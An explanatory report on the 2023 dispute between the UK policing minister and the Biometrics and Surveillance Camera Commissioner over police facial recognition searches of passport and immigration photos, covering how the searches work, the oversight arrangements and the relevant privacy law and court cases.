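# Police facial recognition searches of UK passport photos: the policing minister's 2023 plan and the Biometrics Commissioner's objections

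## How the searches work and what the commissioner oversees

In October 2023 Chris Philp, the UK's policing minister, asked police forces in England and Wales to double the number of facial recognition searches they ran on recorded images. He also asked them to search passport and immigration photos as well as photos of people they had arrested. Fraser Sampson, then the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner ("the commissioner"), warned that this risked being disproportionate and damaging public trust. The dispute was over whose photos the police should search with the technique, which was about ten years old by then.

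### From a CCTV still to a candidate list

After an event, police can use retrospective facial recognition to compare a face from a recorded image with a database of stored photos. The recorded image, or probe, is typically a still from CCTV. It can also come from a phone, dashcam, video doorbell or social media, according to *Police use of Facial Recognition* (2023), a factsheet published during the dispute by the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry. Software finds the face in the probe and converts its features into a template, a set of numbers representing the face. If the software cannot find the eyes, an operator can mark them by hand and run the search again. The system compares the probe's template with the template it holds for each photo in the database and scores how alike each pair is.

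The search returns a ranked list of the stored photos with the highest scores, called the candidate list. A cap limits the number of candidates. *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the National Physical Laboratory's report on its test of the police software, assumes a cap of 200 and notes that working lists may be shorter. The list also excludes photos that score below a minimum, called the face-match threshold. Raising the threshold keeps more uninvolved people off the list but also loses some true matches. In the Laboratory's test, the software found 91.9% of the people who were in the database at a threshold of 0.90 and returned no false candidates. At 0.80 it found 99.0% of them, but 2.7% of the searches for people who were not in the database returned at least one candidate.

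A search cannot find someone whose photo is not on file. Without a threshold, it still returns a full list of the nearest stored faces, all of which belong to other people.

A trained operator therefore has to compare the candidates with the probe image by eye, and passes any match to an investigating officer, who checks it again. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Laboratory's test, police treat the results as intelligence, not evidence, and must look for corroboration before acting on them. A false candidate would have to pass all these checks to lead to a false arrest, but it still presents an uninvolved person to an officer as a possible suspect.

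Police use facial recognition in two other ways. Live facial recognition compares the faces of people passing a camera with a fairly short list of wanted people, and the system deletes a passer-by's image at once if it matches nobody. With operator-initiated facial recognition, an officer uses a phone app to photograph someone in the street and check the picture against arrest photos without taking the person into custody. In *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025), the Home Office reports that ten forces in England and Wales had used live recognition by December 2025 and only two were using the app, whereas every force could search retrospectively. Computing's *UK police use passport, immigration photos in facial recognition without public disclosure* gives the Home Office's position that passport and immigration photos are used only in retrospective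 searches, which compare a single face with a much longer list than live recognition uses.

### Why the size of the database matters

Suppose, for illustration, that the software wrongly matches two different people once in every 10 million comparisons, whichever database it searches. The expected number of false matches in one search is then the number of photos divided by 10 million.

| Database searched (illustrative) | Photos | Expected false candidates | Chance of at least one |
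|---|---|---|---|
| Police National Database | about 20 million | 2 | 86% |
| Passports | 58 million | 5.8 | 99.7% |
| Passports and immigration | 150 million | 15 | over 99.99% |

The last column treats every comparison as independent, although this is not quite true because relatives look alike and one stranger may have several photos on file. The rate is invented but plausible. The Laboratory's 2.7% at a threshold of 0.80 came from a database of about 180,000 photos, which works out very roughly at one false match in 7 million comparisons. But that database was about a hundredth the size of the police one, and the test concerned the police software, so applying the result to 150 million passport and immigration photos would be guesswork.

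An operator can shorten the list again by raising the threshold. Cutting the false candidates from 15 back to 2 would require a false match rate of 1 in 75 million, and at that rate the same software would miss more of the people whose photos are in the database.

A larger database is also more likely to contain the right person, which is why passport photos would be useful to investigators. Someone the police have never arrested has no arrest photo, so a search of the police database for that person can only return strangers or nothing.

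### Whose photos the databases hold

The Police National Database (PND) is an intelligence system that went live in 2011, after an inquiry into the murder of two schoolgirls in Soham in 2002 recommended making local police records viewable nationally. It combines data from all 43 forces in England and Wales, Police Scotland, the Police Service of Northern Ireland, and bodies such as the National Crime Agency. The PND gained face search in 2013 or 2014 (the Home Office has given both dates), and forces now run about 25,000 searches a month. These searches cover about 19 million custody images, the photos police take of people they arrest, whether or not a court later convicts them. In February 2023, Computer Weekly reported Sampson's estimate that police held "probably several million" of these images unlawfully.

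HM Passport Office, part of the Home Office, collects the photos in the passport database so that it can issue passports to the right people and catch fraudulent applications. The photos meet an international standard for pose and quality, which makes them well suited to facial recognition searches. The Passport Office keeps them for 80 years under the Royal Prerogative, the powers that ministers exercise in the Crown's name without needing an Act of Parliament. Most people in the database will never have given the police a reason to photograph them.

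Published figures for the passport database's size range from 45 or 46 million to 58 million, apparently because they count different things. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, puts the number of people at over 45 million. *Revealed*, an account of the searches by the campaign group Privacy International, puts the number of searchable photos at over 58 million. The 46 million figure is presumably another count of passport holders, since it is close to POST's. More photos than people is to be expected, because photos are kept for 80 years and an old one can remain after someone renews their passport. Custody images also outnumber the people in them, and the 180,000 or so police photos in the Laboratory's test came from about 116,000 people. The arithmetic above depends on the number of photos, because the software compares photos.

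The immigration database holds photos of foreign nationals. UK Visas and Immigration, another part of the Home Office, collects them from people applying for visas or residence, including EU citizens who applied to stay after Brexit. Nobody outside the department seems to have a firm count, but Privacy International writes that the database "is thought to hold" about 92 million photographs. That is more than the UK's population, so many of the photos must show people who live elsewhere or who appear more than once. Adding the 58 million passport photos gives a combined total of 150 million, which Biometric Update's *Clandestine facial recognition searches of civil databases by UK police surge* (2025) also uses.

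### How police obtain a passport or immigration search

Police officers cannot search either Home Office database themselves, so they ask Home Office staff to run the search. The Home Office's *Handling facial image search requests from law enforcement organisations* (2026) sets out the current rules.

Before requesting a search, a police force must check its own records and the national ones, and pursue any other reasonable line of enquiry. An officer then fills in a template, normally with the approval of someone of inspector rank, and sends it by secure email. The request goes to the Passport Office if the force believes the person is British and to UK Visas and Immigration if it believes the person is foreign. A force that does not know must send a request to each. If the force holds a foreign national's fingerprints, it must search those first. At the Home Office, only specially trained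 Immigration Fingerprint Bureau caseworkers and passport counter-fraud officers handle requests. They decide whether a request meets the policy before they search. At least two members of staff must then confirm a match by eye before anything goes back to the police.

If the staff confirm a match, the force can receive the photo, name, date of birth, nationality and passport number, and sometimes a last known address. The guidance warns that the staff's judgement is not an expert opinion. If a force finds it has received the wrong person's details, it must delete them immediately.

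The Home Office's 2025 consultation lists five criteria that staff must apply:

- The search is in the public interest.
- It is likely to achieve its aim.
- The police have exhausted reasonable alternatives that intrude less.
- The intrusion on privacy is proportionate to the aim.
- The Home Office can lawfully share the result.

(The guidance lists only the first four and deals with lawful sharing elsewhere.) Under proportionality, staff may run a search only for serious crime, for national security or to prevent a serious risk to life. "Serious crime" includes any sexual offence, as well as any act that could normally bring a prison sentence of at least two years and involves violence, grooming, online criminality or the prospect of substantial financial gain. A good deal of ordinary fraud would qualify, because the test is the sentence an offence could attract rather than the one a court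 would be likely to pass. Staff must also weigh the harm in the particular case, and they can refuse a search.

The guidance states that a search could affect the privacy of everyone in the database, including people who are not matched. Yet nobody outside the police and the Home Office approves a request in advance, and a force that disagrees with a refusal can ask a Home Office team leader to review it.

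None of this was public when Philp and Sampson were arguing. The Home Office's publication log shows that it first published the policy on 15 September 2025, nearly two years later. Version 1.0 of *Handling facial image search requests from Law Enforcement Organisations* (2025) is marked "This is new guidance". The Home Office amended the request template a week later and issued version 2.0 in April 2026. Before the policy came out, police sent requests to the Passport Office, which authorised them case by case, as the National Police Chiefs' Council confirmed to Liberty Investigates for *Police secretly conducting facial recognition searches of passport database*. The Home Office told Liberty Investigates that it ran such searches only for the most serious offences. There may well have been internal rules to that effect, but the public could not check a search against them.

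### The commissioner's powers

The commissioner has no role in this procedure. The office combines two posts that Parliament created in the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012, Biometrics Commissioner and Surveillance Camera Commissioner. Both were part-time until the Home Office decided to appoint one full-time person to hold them. Sampson, a solicitor and former police officer, started on 1 March 2021. The Home Office explained in *Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner* (2021) that it made the change because both roles were facing the same questions about police use of automated facial recognition. It also said that the duties of each role would stay the same, so the joint appointment brought no new power over facial recognition.

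Sampson's authority as Biometrics Commissioner covered DNA and fingerprints. Chief officers who want to keep the DNA or fingerprints of someone they arrested for a serious offence but did not charge can apply to the commissioner for consent. They made 140 applications in 2022–23, according to Sampson's last annual report as Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner (2024). He also reviewed chief officers' decisions to keep such material on national security grounds and could order it to be destroyed. He agreed with 438 of the 447 decisions he reviewed that year. The commissioner has no equivalent powers over facial images, and the Home Office conceded in its 2025 consultation that the rules on these images lack the specific statutory oversight that DNA and fingerprints have.

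The commissioner has even less power in the camera role. Under section 34 of the Act, the commissioner must encourage compliance with the government's Surveillance Camera Code of Practice, review how the code works and give advice about it. The code covers cameras that police forces and councils run in public places. A commissioner could therefore comment on facial recognition and report on it to Parliament every year, but could not stop a search or order anyone to delete a photo, so Sampson's objections in October 2023 carried weight only as informed advice. Formal power over photos in the passport and immigration databases belongs to the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection authority, which can issue enforcement notices and fines.

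Sampson's term ended on 31 October 2023, and a bill then before Parliament, the Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill, would have abolished both his roles along with the camera code. The government argued that the existing arrangements were too complicated and that other bodies, above all the Information Commissioner, already did the same work. Sampson commissioned two professors who specialise in surveillance, Pete Fussey and William Webster, to analyse what would be lost. In *Changes to the functions of the BSCC* (2023), they rejected the claim of duplication. They argued that data protection law does not cover every effect surveillance can have on people, such as deterring them from attending a protest, and that the Information Commissioner's request for more resources suggested it was not already doing the work. They also pointed out that the bill transferred only casework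 on DNA and fingerprints to a successor, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, and did not mention newer biometrics such as facial recognition.

Both authors had led parts of the commissioner's national camera strategy, so they had ties to the office they were defending, but anyone could check their point about the casework against the bill. The commissioner had no control over passport searches, so abolishing the office would not have weakened any existing control over them. It would have ended the annual report to Parliament and removed an official whose job included raising concerns.

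The government abandoned the bill in the run-up to the 2024 election, according to Biometric Update's *The UK finally has a biometrics and surveillance camera commissioner again*, and the office survived but was mostly vacant. Tony Eastaugh, a former head of immigration enforcement, replaced Sampson on an interim basis and left in August 2024. Francesca Whitelaw KC became interim Biometrics Commissioner on 1 July 2025, while the surveillance camera post stayed vacant. William Webster, co-author of the 2023 analysis, took on both roles on 1 November 2025 for a two-year term. A year into his term, the government proposed a new independent body that would take over and expand the existing oversight roles, in the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026).

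## The minister's case and the commissioner's objections

In early October 2023, Philp asked police forces to search passport photos, and at the end of the month he asked them to run more searches of the police's own photos. Sampson objected to the passport plan, but he had already told Parliament that he wanted police to make more use of retrospective searches, so their disagreement was narrower than the headlines suggested.

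### What Philp asked for

Philp announced the passport plan at a fringe event of the Conservative Party conference in Manchester. The campaign group Big Brother Watch (2023) published its response on 2 October. He said he would ask forces to search the PND and "other databases like the passport database", "not just for shoplifting, but for crime generally", according to Computer Weekly's *Policing minister wants to use UK passport data in facial recognition*. He wanted forces to start at once, searching each database separately. He said that within two years a new platform would let an officer "press one button" to search them all.

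The minister wanted the platform to cover the immigration database too, according to The Record's *UK passport database to be used to identify suspects from CCTV footage*. The Home Office had already spent most of a decade trying to link its databases, so the two-year promise was ambitious.

Philp made the second request in an open letter to chief constables and to police and crime commissioners, the elected officials who oversee forces. In the *Letter to police on AI-enabled facial recognition searches* (2023), published on 29 October, he asked them to double their searches of the PND by May 2024, to more than 200,000 (presumably over a year). He also encouraged "routine use" of retrospective searches "across the entire range of crimes".

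Philp did not mention passports in the letter, but said the government had committed to spending £17.5 million by the end of the 2025–26 financial year on a system that could allow "seamless searching of all databases of images the police can access". Police could already ask the Home Office to search passport photos for them, so he may have been describing the one-button platform in vaguer terms. But the target of 200,000 applied only to the PND.

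### Philp's reasons

Police were failing to solve much ordinary crime. They never identified a suspect in more than 54% of the shoplifting offences reported the year before, according to Home Office statistics that The Record cites. Retailers were angry. Paul Gerrard of the Co-op, which has 2,400 stores, told the same party conference that thieves stole an estimated £70 million of its stock a year and that its staff had suffered more than 900 assaults in eight months.

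The public was recording far more of this crime on phones, dashcams and video doorbells. Philp argued that recent software could match even a blurred or partly hidden face, so police could now identify people from pictures that had once been useless. Forces varied widely in how much they searched. Essex ran the most PND searches per officer, and Philp thought the others could do much more. He also urged them to search the whole PND, not just their own local photos.

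The Home Office supported the letter with examples of solved cases in a news release, *Police urged to double AI-enabled facial recognition searches* (2023). South Wales Police used CCTV footage to identify Craig Walters, who had attacked a woman after following her off a bus, and arrested him within 48 hours. He received a life sentence in 2021. Police in Coventry caught a murder suspect by matching pictures a member of the public had taken in a nightclub to "a known individual". Philp also argued that faster identification would free officers for other work.

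These are good reasons to search the PND more often. They support the passport plan less, because the release includes no case that police solved with a passport photo. Its claim that the technology was "100% accurate when used on still images" is also weaker support for the plan. That figure came from a test of the algorithm that the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police were using, and the release does not say whether searches of the PND or the passport database used the same one.

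The case for passport photos depends on offenders whom the police have never arrested. Many of them probably have a passport, since Computer Weekly reports that just over 86% of the public held at least one at the 2021 census. If a stranger with no record commits a murder or a rape, a passport search might be the only way to identify them from an image. The benefit for shoplifting is much less clear. Philp gave no estimate of how many unidentified thieves had never been arrested, and persistent shoplifters are probably more likely than most people to have a custody photo already.

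Philp also said that there was no legal barrier to the searches. Biometric Update's *UK minister wants police biometric passport database searches to catch shoplifters* takes this claim from the Daily Mail's report of the conference, and Rachel Rothwell, a legal journalist, gives the same account in the Law Gazette. According to The Record, Philp said that police already had the authority to use the passport database and lacked only a practical way to do so.

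### Sampson's objections

Sampson replied through the BBC in the same week. He said the state holds good photographs of much of the population, which people had to hand over "as a condition of, say, driving and international travel". If it routinely compared all of them with the images from every suspected crime, "simply because it can", he saw a significant risk that this would be disproportionate and damage public trust. The BBC's *Police access to passport photos 'risks public trust'* quotes him as saying that the police should avoid giving people the impression that they were in a "digital line-up".

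The argument about proportionality is roughly that every search intrudes on the same tens of millions of people, whether the crime is a murder or the theft of a bottle of gin. Solving the theft brings far less benefit, so a search that is easy to justify for the murder may be hard to justify for the theft, and making such searches routine multiplies the intrusion.

Sampson was objecting to routine searching, and his statement does not rule out a passport search in a particular serious case. Philp could fairly have replied that he had never proposed to search for every suspected incident, although "crime generally" comes close. He could also have said that the intrusion on most passport holders is very slight, because software makes the comparisons and officers see only the photos that reach the candidate list. It is hard for both sides to decide how much weight to give an unseen comparison,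 though the Home Office's later guidance counts it as a possible effect on privacy.

Sampson also told Computer Weekly that he was worried about the state pooling its records. Once it combined photos with vehicle licensing data and the records of number plate cameras, which log where cars go, it would have "a hugely intrusive and sprawling visibility of citizens", most of them not reasonably suspected of anything. Philp had not proposed adding number plate records, so Sampson was objecting to what a one-button platform might lead to. The strength of his objection depends on how likely later ministers would be to add to the platform.

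The commissioner went further in an interview as he left office, published in Computer Weekly as *Outgoing police tech watchdog warns of declining oversight*. He compared the passport plan to "trawling the entire digital ocean" in the hope of catching somebody, and warned against doing something "just because you can". He thought that if the intrusion had a chilling effect, making people uneasy about going about their lawful business, this counted against it being proportionate.

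The comparison with trawling fits live facial recognition better, since live cameras scan whoever walks past. A retrospective search starts from a particular crime and a particular face, and resembles a trawl only in the number of uninvolved people it covers.

Sampson also thought facial recognition could help police find missing people, locate terror suspects and catch people who use child abuse websites. He feared that police would lose the trust they needed to do this by first using the technology in more controversial ways.

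### His support for the technology

According to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Oral evidence* (2023), Sampson told MPs and peers in February 2023, eight months before the dispute, that software that could check faces in recorded footage against "known criminals" was a game changer, and that police should use it "much more" for crimes that had already happened. That is close to what Philp asked for in his letter. Sampson had a serious complaint about the photos in the PND, because police had unlawfully kept so many of people who were never convicted, but he did not object to searching recorded images as such.

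He warned the committee that using software to identify many more suspects, without adding investigators, would create a bottleneck. That warning bears directly on Philp's promise to save police time. Gerrard, giving evidence for the Co-op, said that police had failed to attend more than 70% of the serious retail crimes reported, however good the evidence, which suggests that the bottleneck already existed. A name from the passport database would not have helped much if nobody was available to act on it.

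Sampson signed the letter introducing his last annual report as Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner on 30 October 2023, the day after the Home Office published Philp's letter. In it he called himself "a firm advocate for the appropriate use of facial matching" by the police and for an accountability framework that kept pace with the technology. He thought the Home Office's "narrow and disconnected focus" was putting both at risk. Biometric Update's *UK Commissioner defends face biometrics use by police as practical necessity* reports that soon after his appointment he told the Financial Times he opposed a complete ban on police use and preferred to leave discretion to decision makers.

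Sampson himself made an argument for searching that was better than most of Philp's. Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids inhuman or degrading treatment. In DSD, a case about the Metropolitan Police's failure to stop a serial sex offender, the UK Supreme Court held that police must investigate such treatment effectively. Sampson told the committee he agreed up to a point that "just because we can doesn't mean that we should", but said that in some areas, if the police can do something, that might mean they should.

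Sampson developed the point in an April 2026 column, *Just because they can*. He argues that facial recognition is now cheap and reliable enough to change what an effective investigation looks like, so police who decline to use it may have to explain themselves to a victim. He was writing mainly about live recognition, but the reasoning applies just as well to a passport search for an unidentified rapist. It does not extend to shoplifting, which is not inhuman or degrading treatment, so it supports the limited searches that police could already request but not Philp's wider plan.

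By August 2024 Sampson was a non-executive director of Facewatch, a company that sells facial recognition to shops, as he discloses under his columns. The role gives him a commercial interest in the technology's acceptance, which is a reason to discount his later praise for it somewhat.

### How others responded

Computer Weekly asked the Home Office whether Philp had been announcing policy or giving a personal view. A spokesperson did not answer directly, but said that facial recognition helped police find people wanted for "serious crimes, as well as missing or vulnerable people", and that the department was working towards seamless searching of relevant images where this was "necessary and proportionate". Philp had been talking about shoplifting, so the department was defending a narrower plan than the one he had described.

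Over the next few months the government's public position narrowed further. On 5 December 2023 Lord Sharpe of Epsom, answering for the Home Office, said police could request passport searches only "on a limited basis in support of the most serious law enforcement investigations", according to Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2023). Philp used almost the same words in a letter to Privacy International and other groups on 20 March 2024. Philp (2024) wrote that going further "would require significant policy work and likely further consultation and scrutiny", although in October 2023 he had told the conference that he was asking forces to do it now. He did not say that he had changed his mind, but consultation and scrutiny were much of what his critics had wanted.

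Brian Plastow, the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner, criticised the plan more strongly than Sampson had. In *Commissioner responds to statement by Policing Minister for England and Wales*, he called it "egregious" and "unethical and potentially unlawful". He thought that police having passport and driving licence photos "bulk washed" against images from low-level crime scenes was neither proportionate nor strictly necessary. Sampson had said the plan risked being disproportionate but had not called it unlawful.

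Plastow also objected on constitutional grounds. Policing is largely devolved, and Scotland and Northern Ireland help fund the PND and supply data to it, yet Philp had announced plans for it without consulting them. Plastow said that in Scotland the searches would conflict with his statutory code of practice, which the Scottish Parliament had approved. Sampson had no comparable code for facial images in databases, which may partly explain why he put his case in terms of risk and trust.

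In the week of Philp's speech, 38 MPs and 27 peers signed a joint statement with 31 campaign groups. The signatories included the Conservative former minister David Davis, the Liberal Democrat leader Ed Davey and four of the eight committee members who had questioned Sampson in February. Big Brother Watch's *65 parliamentarians call for “immediate stop” to live facial recognition surveillance* presents the statement alongside criticism of the passport plan. But the signatories asked police and companies to stop using live facial recognition, and did not mention passport photos or retrospective searches. The statement is evidence of unease in Parliament about facial recognition generally, but we cannot infer from it how many of the 65 opposed searching passport photos. Davis later opposed these searches explicitly, arguing that people had not provided their data for this purpose.

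### Where the two men part

Sampson accepts that the Court of Appeal found a sufficient legal framework for police to use facial recognition, and he did not claim that it was illegal. But he distinguishes having an express power from merely finding no law against something, and wrote in *Policing and facial recognition* in 2024 that in this field "we sometimes have more absence than expression". Philp treated the lack of a prohibition as enough. He relied on the police's common law powers to prevent and detect crime, together with general data protection, equality and human rights law, and called this combination comprehensive.

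Sampson wanted Parliament to deal with the subject directly. His office had pointed out in a 2021 blog post, *What we talk about when we talk about biometrics*, that an Act sets out what police must do to take a suspect's boot print but does not mention the mass capture of facial images. In a May 2026 column, *Certainty vs flexibility*, Sampson shares the Metropolitan Police Commissioner's worry about over-regulation but still argues for more legal certainty.

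Philp's handling of driving licences gives Sampson's view some support. On 12 December 2023 he told the Commons that a clause of the Criminal Justice Bill contained a power for police to run facial recognition searches on driving licence records. In *Criminal Justice Bill*, a letter written as chair of the Joint Committee on Human Rights, Cherry (2024) quotes the remark and asks for urgent clarification. It is odd to seek an Act of Parliament for searches of one set of photos while telling police to search a similar set without one, though Philp was not necessarily contradicting himself, because different rules can govern different databases.

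Philp would have let police search the photos for any crime, subject to the general requirement that each search be necessary and proportionate. Sampson thought that the original reason for collecting a photo should matter. People usually call this concern mission creep, the gradual use of data or a power for purposes beyond the original one. Sampson did not use the phrase in any of these statements, but at the February hearing Baroness Kennedy, a barrister and Labour peer, asked him whether police were creating a national database "by creep". He agreed that this had happened with photographs, and called the results "inadvertent databases".

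Kennedy was asking about photos that police had failed to delete, whereas the passport plan was a deliberate decision to reuse photos that the government was entitled to keep. Sampson asked for clear oversight and accountability, but his objection would have been stronger if he had also said which crimes, if any, were serious enough to justify a passport search.

The critics meant different things by consent. Silkie Carlo, director of Big Brother Watch, objected that passport holders had not agreed to the searches and could not opt out. Plastow said people had given their photos "voluntarily" for a specific purpose. Sampson's description is more accurate, since nobody can get a passport without supplying a photo, and agreement to one compulsory use is poor evidence of agreement to another. But individual consent cannot be the only test, because police take custody photos without asking permission,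 and a database that suspects could leave at will would be of little use to the police.

Sampson's view was closer to policing by consent, the British idea that police authority depends on public approval. He told Computer Weekly that officials saw trust as a "desired outcome" of new technology when it ought to be an "essential input" that police earned before introducing it. Philp expected careful checks and solved crimes to maintain public confidence as use grew. The public had no say beforehand on the use of passport photos, because police didn't announce it. Liberty Investigates later revealed that they had been having the photos searched since at least 2019. Tony Porter, a former surveillance camera commissioner and assistant chief constable, said after the revelation that the government should have explained publicly how and why the searches were legitimate.

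## Whether the law allows the searches

Philp said there was no legal barrier to searching passport photos, which is true in the narrow sense that no Act of Parliament forbids it. But a public authority that intrudes on people's privacy also needs a legal basis with clear limits and a purpose that justifies the intrusion. The law therefore probably allows police to search passport photos to identify a murderer, but probably did not allow the routine searches for shoplifters that Philp had in mind. No court has decided either question.

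### Where the power comes from

The police rely on the common law, which judges have developed case by case. It allows officers to collect, keep and use information to prevent and detect crime, so they can take a still from CCTV and ask another organisation who it shows. But it does not settle whether that organisation may search its own records to answer. Home Office staff run the passport searches, so the department needs its own lawful basis.

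The Home Office's powers over the passport and immigration databases differ. In its December 2025 consultation, the department explained that the UK Borders Act 2007 governs how long it may keep biometrics from most immigration applications, whereas it keeps passport data for 80 years under the Royal Prerogative. Foreign nationals therefore have a statutory protection that British citizens lack. Ministers cannot use the prerogative to override an Act, and courts can review how they use it, but it contains no rules about searches. The rules on when the police can have a passport photo searched are in data protection law and Home Office policy.

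Under the Data Protection Act 2018, police forces and government departments that use biometric data to identify someone for law enforcement must have the person's consent or show that the processing is "strictly necessary". Nobody asks passport holders for consent, so the searches must be strictly necessary. That is easier to show for a rape with no other leads than for a shop theft where officers have not yet asked staff who the thief is.

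Data protection law also restricts the reuse of personal data for a new purpose, a rule similar to Sampson's objection, but it has long made allowances for detecting crime. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lists crime detection among the purposes that count as compatible with the original one. A search is therefore not unlawful merely because the person supplied the photo to get a passport. The original purpose matters more under human rights law, where a court can weigh it against the benefit of the search.

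### The Article 8 tests

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life, and the Human Rights Act 1998 requires public authorities to respect that right. They may interfere with it only if the interference is "in accordance with the law" and necessary for an aim such as preventing crime.

To be in accordance with the law, an interference must have some basis in domestic law. People must also be able to find the rules and foresee roughly how officials will apply them, and the rules must limit officials' discretion. A published policy can help meet these requirements, so a specific Act is not always necessary. But the more intrusive the power, the more precise the rules must be.

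Police had passport photos searched from at least 2019, but the Home Office did not publish its criteria until September 2025, so for six years a passport holder could not have foreseen how staff would apply them. The searches from those years are the hardest to defend, and Philp proposed expanding them in 2023. The published policy is a real improvement, but the Home Office can rewrite it without asking Parliament.

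The second requirement is proportionality. Courts ask whether the aim is important enough to limit a right, whether the measure helps to achieve it, whether a less intrusive measure would also achieve it, and whether the measure strikes a fair balance between the interests of the individual and those of the community.

A search for an unidentified murderer should pass if the police have already tried their own records and other leads. A search for a shoplifter also has a legitimate aim, but is much more likely to fail the last two tests. The outcome depends on how much weight a court gives to the intrusion on everyone else in the database. Two lines of cases are relevant to this, one about keeping photos of innocent people and one about scanning their faces.

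### Photos the police should have deleted

In June 2012 the High Court ruled on custody images in a case called RMC. One claimant was a woman arrested for allegedly assaulting a community support officer who had stopped her for cycling on a footpath. The other was a boy arrested at 12 on suspicion of rape. Neither was prosecuted, but the Metropolitan Police refused to delete their photos.

The judges held that keeping the photos breached Article 8. They followed the European Court of Human Rights, which had ruled in 2008 that the UK could not indiscriminately keep the DNA and fingerprints of unconvicted people. The force's policy was disproportionate because it did not distinguish enough between convicted and unconvicted people. The judges gave the police time to revise the policy rather than ordering an immediate purge, but said the revision should take months, not years.

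The Home Office took until February 2017 to publish a review of the rules. Under the new arrangements, people without a conviction could ask a force to delete their photo, and the force would normally have to agree. This wrongly put the burden on the individual, who had to know that the photo existed and apply to have it removed, even if the police had no good reason to keep it.

That is how Sampson could tell the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2023 that there were probably still several million such photos. Police bodies explained that the PND could not delete records in bulk. Sampson did not accept this as an excuse, since a force could hardly tell people that its own database's design kept it from obeying the High Court. The PND went live a year before the ruling, so its designers may not have expected to need bulk deletion, but by 2023 the police and the Home Office had had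 more than ten years to add it.

Modernising the Police National Database (PND) would have been an obvious opportunity to delete the photos that forces hold unlawfully. But attempts to modernise it failed because they did not meet acceptable standards of time, cost and quality, according to the Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026). The Home Office said in its consultation that the new law must set out when police can take, keep and use facial images, but setting better rules would not in itself delete the photos already held.

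RMC establishes that holding an innocent person's photo for police use can breach Article 8 even if nobody looks at it. It does not decide whether police can have passport photos searched, because the Passport Office has a good reason to keep them. Searching passport photos also means that a passport holder who persuades a force to delete their custody image can still appear in a search for a serious offender.

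Police had not complied with the court's ruling on the photos they already held, which is perhaps more damaging to Philp's position than the ruling itself. He was asking the public to trust that careful checks would govern a much larger set of photos.

### What the courts have said about facial recognition

The leading case on facial recognition is Bridges. South Wales Police's live cameras scanned Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, while he was shopping in 2017 and again at a protest in 2018. He challenged the force in court with support from the rights group Liberty, and the Court of Appeal ruled in his favour in August 2020.

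The court found that the force's policies left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras, so the scanning was not in accordance with the law. The force had also failed to properly assess the effects on data protection, and had not done enough to check whether the software was biased by race or sex. The judges did not say that police needed a new Act. Clearer policies could fill the gaps, and in that sense Sampson could accept that the court had found a sufficient framework.

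In Bridges, South Wales Police could rely on the common law, data protection law, equality law and a surveillance camera code, but it still lost because its own rules were too loose. The case is therefore poor support for treating general law as comprehensive. A request to search passport photos for "crime generally", with no published criteria, looks open to the same criticism.

Another part of the judgment favours Philp. The court thought the scanning had been proportionate because its effect on Bridges was negligible. His lawyers argued that the judges should also count the effect on everyone else the cameras had scanned. The judges replied that a slight intrusion does not carry more weight just because many people experience it. This is a serious problem for Sampson's objection, which relied partly on the number of people in the passport database.

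I would not treat it as decisive.

The live cameras deleted Bridges's data almost at once, and the police had publicised their use. Passport holders receive no notice of a search, and their photos stay on file for 80 years. The Home Office has also come closer to Sampson's view than the court did. Its consultation lists the factors that it thinks determine how far a search interferes with privacy, including the size of the database and whether people gave their data for another purpose, "such as in connection with a passport application".

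The High Court's judgment of 21 April 2026 in Thompson, and the appeal that followed, also concern live cameras. Shaun Thompson, a community worker whom the Metropolitan Police's system had wrongly flagged as a wanted man, brought the case with Silkie Carlo of Big Brother Watch. They argued that the force's policy still gave officers too much choice over where to use the cameras. A ruling on that point may help show how precise a facial recognition policy has to be, but it cannot settle whether the Home Office may search photos people supplied for passports.

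In 2025, Big Brother Watch and Privacy International sent legal letters to the Home Office and the Metropolitan Police. They argued that the searches had no clear basis in law, that the public and Parliament had not known about them, and that they interfered disproportionately with the privacy of millions of people. Such letters let a public body respond before anyone starts a court claim. They have not so far led to a judgment on passport searches.

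The policy that the Home Office published that September partly addresses the complaint about secrecy, at least for later searches, but it is not the specific Act that the campaigners say is missing. Their case looks strongest against searches made before the policy was published, and weakest against a search made today for a killer under the published criteria.

### What the government asked in 2025

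The Labour government that took office in 2024 agreed with Philp that police could use facial recognition lawfully, but not that the existing law was comprehensive. The Home Office called that law a "patchwork" in a consultation it opened on 4 December 2025. It said a resident of Croydon would typically have to read four pieces of legislation, a national guidance document and local policies to understand why live facial recognition cameras were on the high street. It concluded that the framework did not give police enough confidence to use the technology at much greater scale, and did not consistently reassure the public.

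Two of the questions were about passport and immigration photos. According to question 12, the systems "could be enabled" to let police search other government databases if they could not identify someone from their own records and certain conditions were met. That would be a considerable change, since only Home Office staff can search the photos now. The arrangement resembles Philp's one-button platform, except that police would search their own records first.

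The question then asked people to accept or reject searches on three grounds, which were "serious" offences, safeguarding (for example, finding a missing or vulnerable person), and identifying people who were injured, unwell or dead. The safeguarding ground could be broader than the current policy, which requires a serious risk to life. The Home Office did not define "serious" here, although the definition would settle most of the argument between Philp and Sampson. If it covered every theft, the offences ground would barely restrict searches.

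Question 13 was about safeguards. A senior officer or an independent body could approve each request, and either could review the records afterwards. Independent approval would change current practice the most. It would take time and money, though emergencies could be exempt.

### How regulators, campaigners and police responded

Few respondents defended the law as it stood. The Independent Reviewer of Terrorism and State Threat Legislation's *Response to Biometrics Consultation 2025/6* (2026) agreed with the government that neither the police nor the public could have enough confidence in the law. This endorsement is useful because the reviewer was partly concerned that police lacked the confidence to use facial recognition where it was appropriate.

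In its *Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026), the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) supported responsible police use of facial recognition but insisted that data protection law remain central. Biometric Update's *UK data watchdog responds to govt consultation* reports that the ICO wanted the new legislation to be more specific about facial recognition and to build on the existing protections. Otherwise, a new power to search passport photos could weaken the strict necessity test that already applies.

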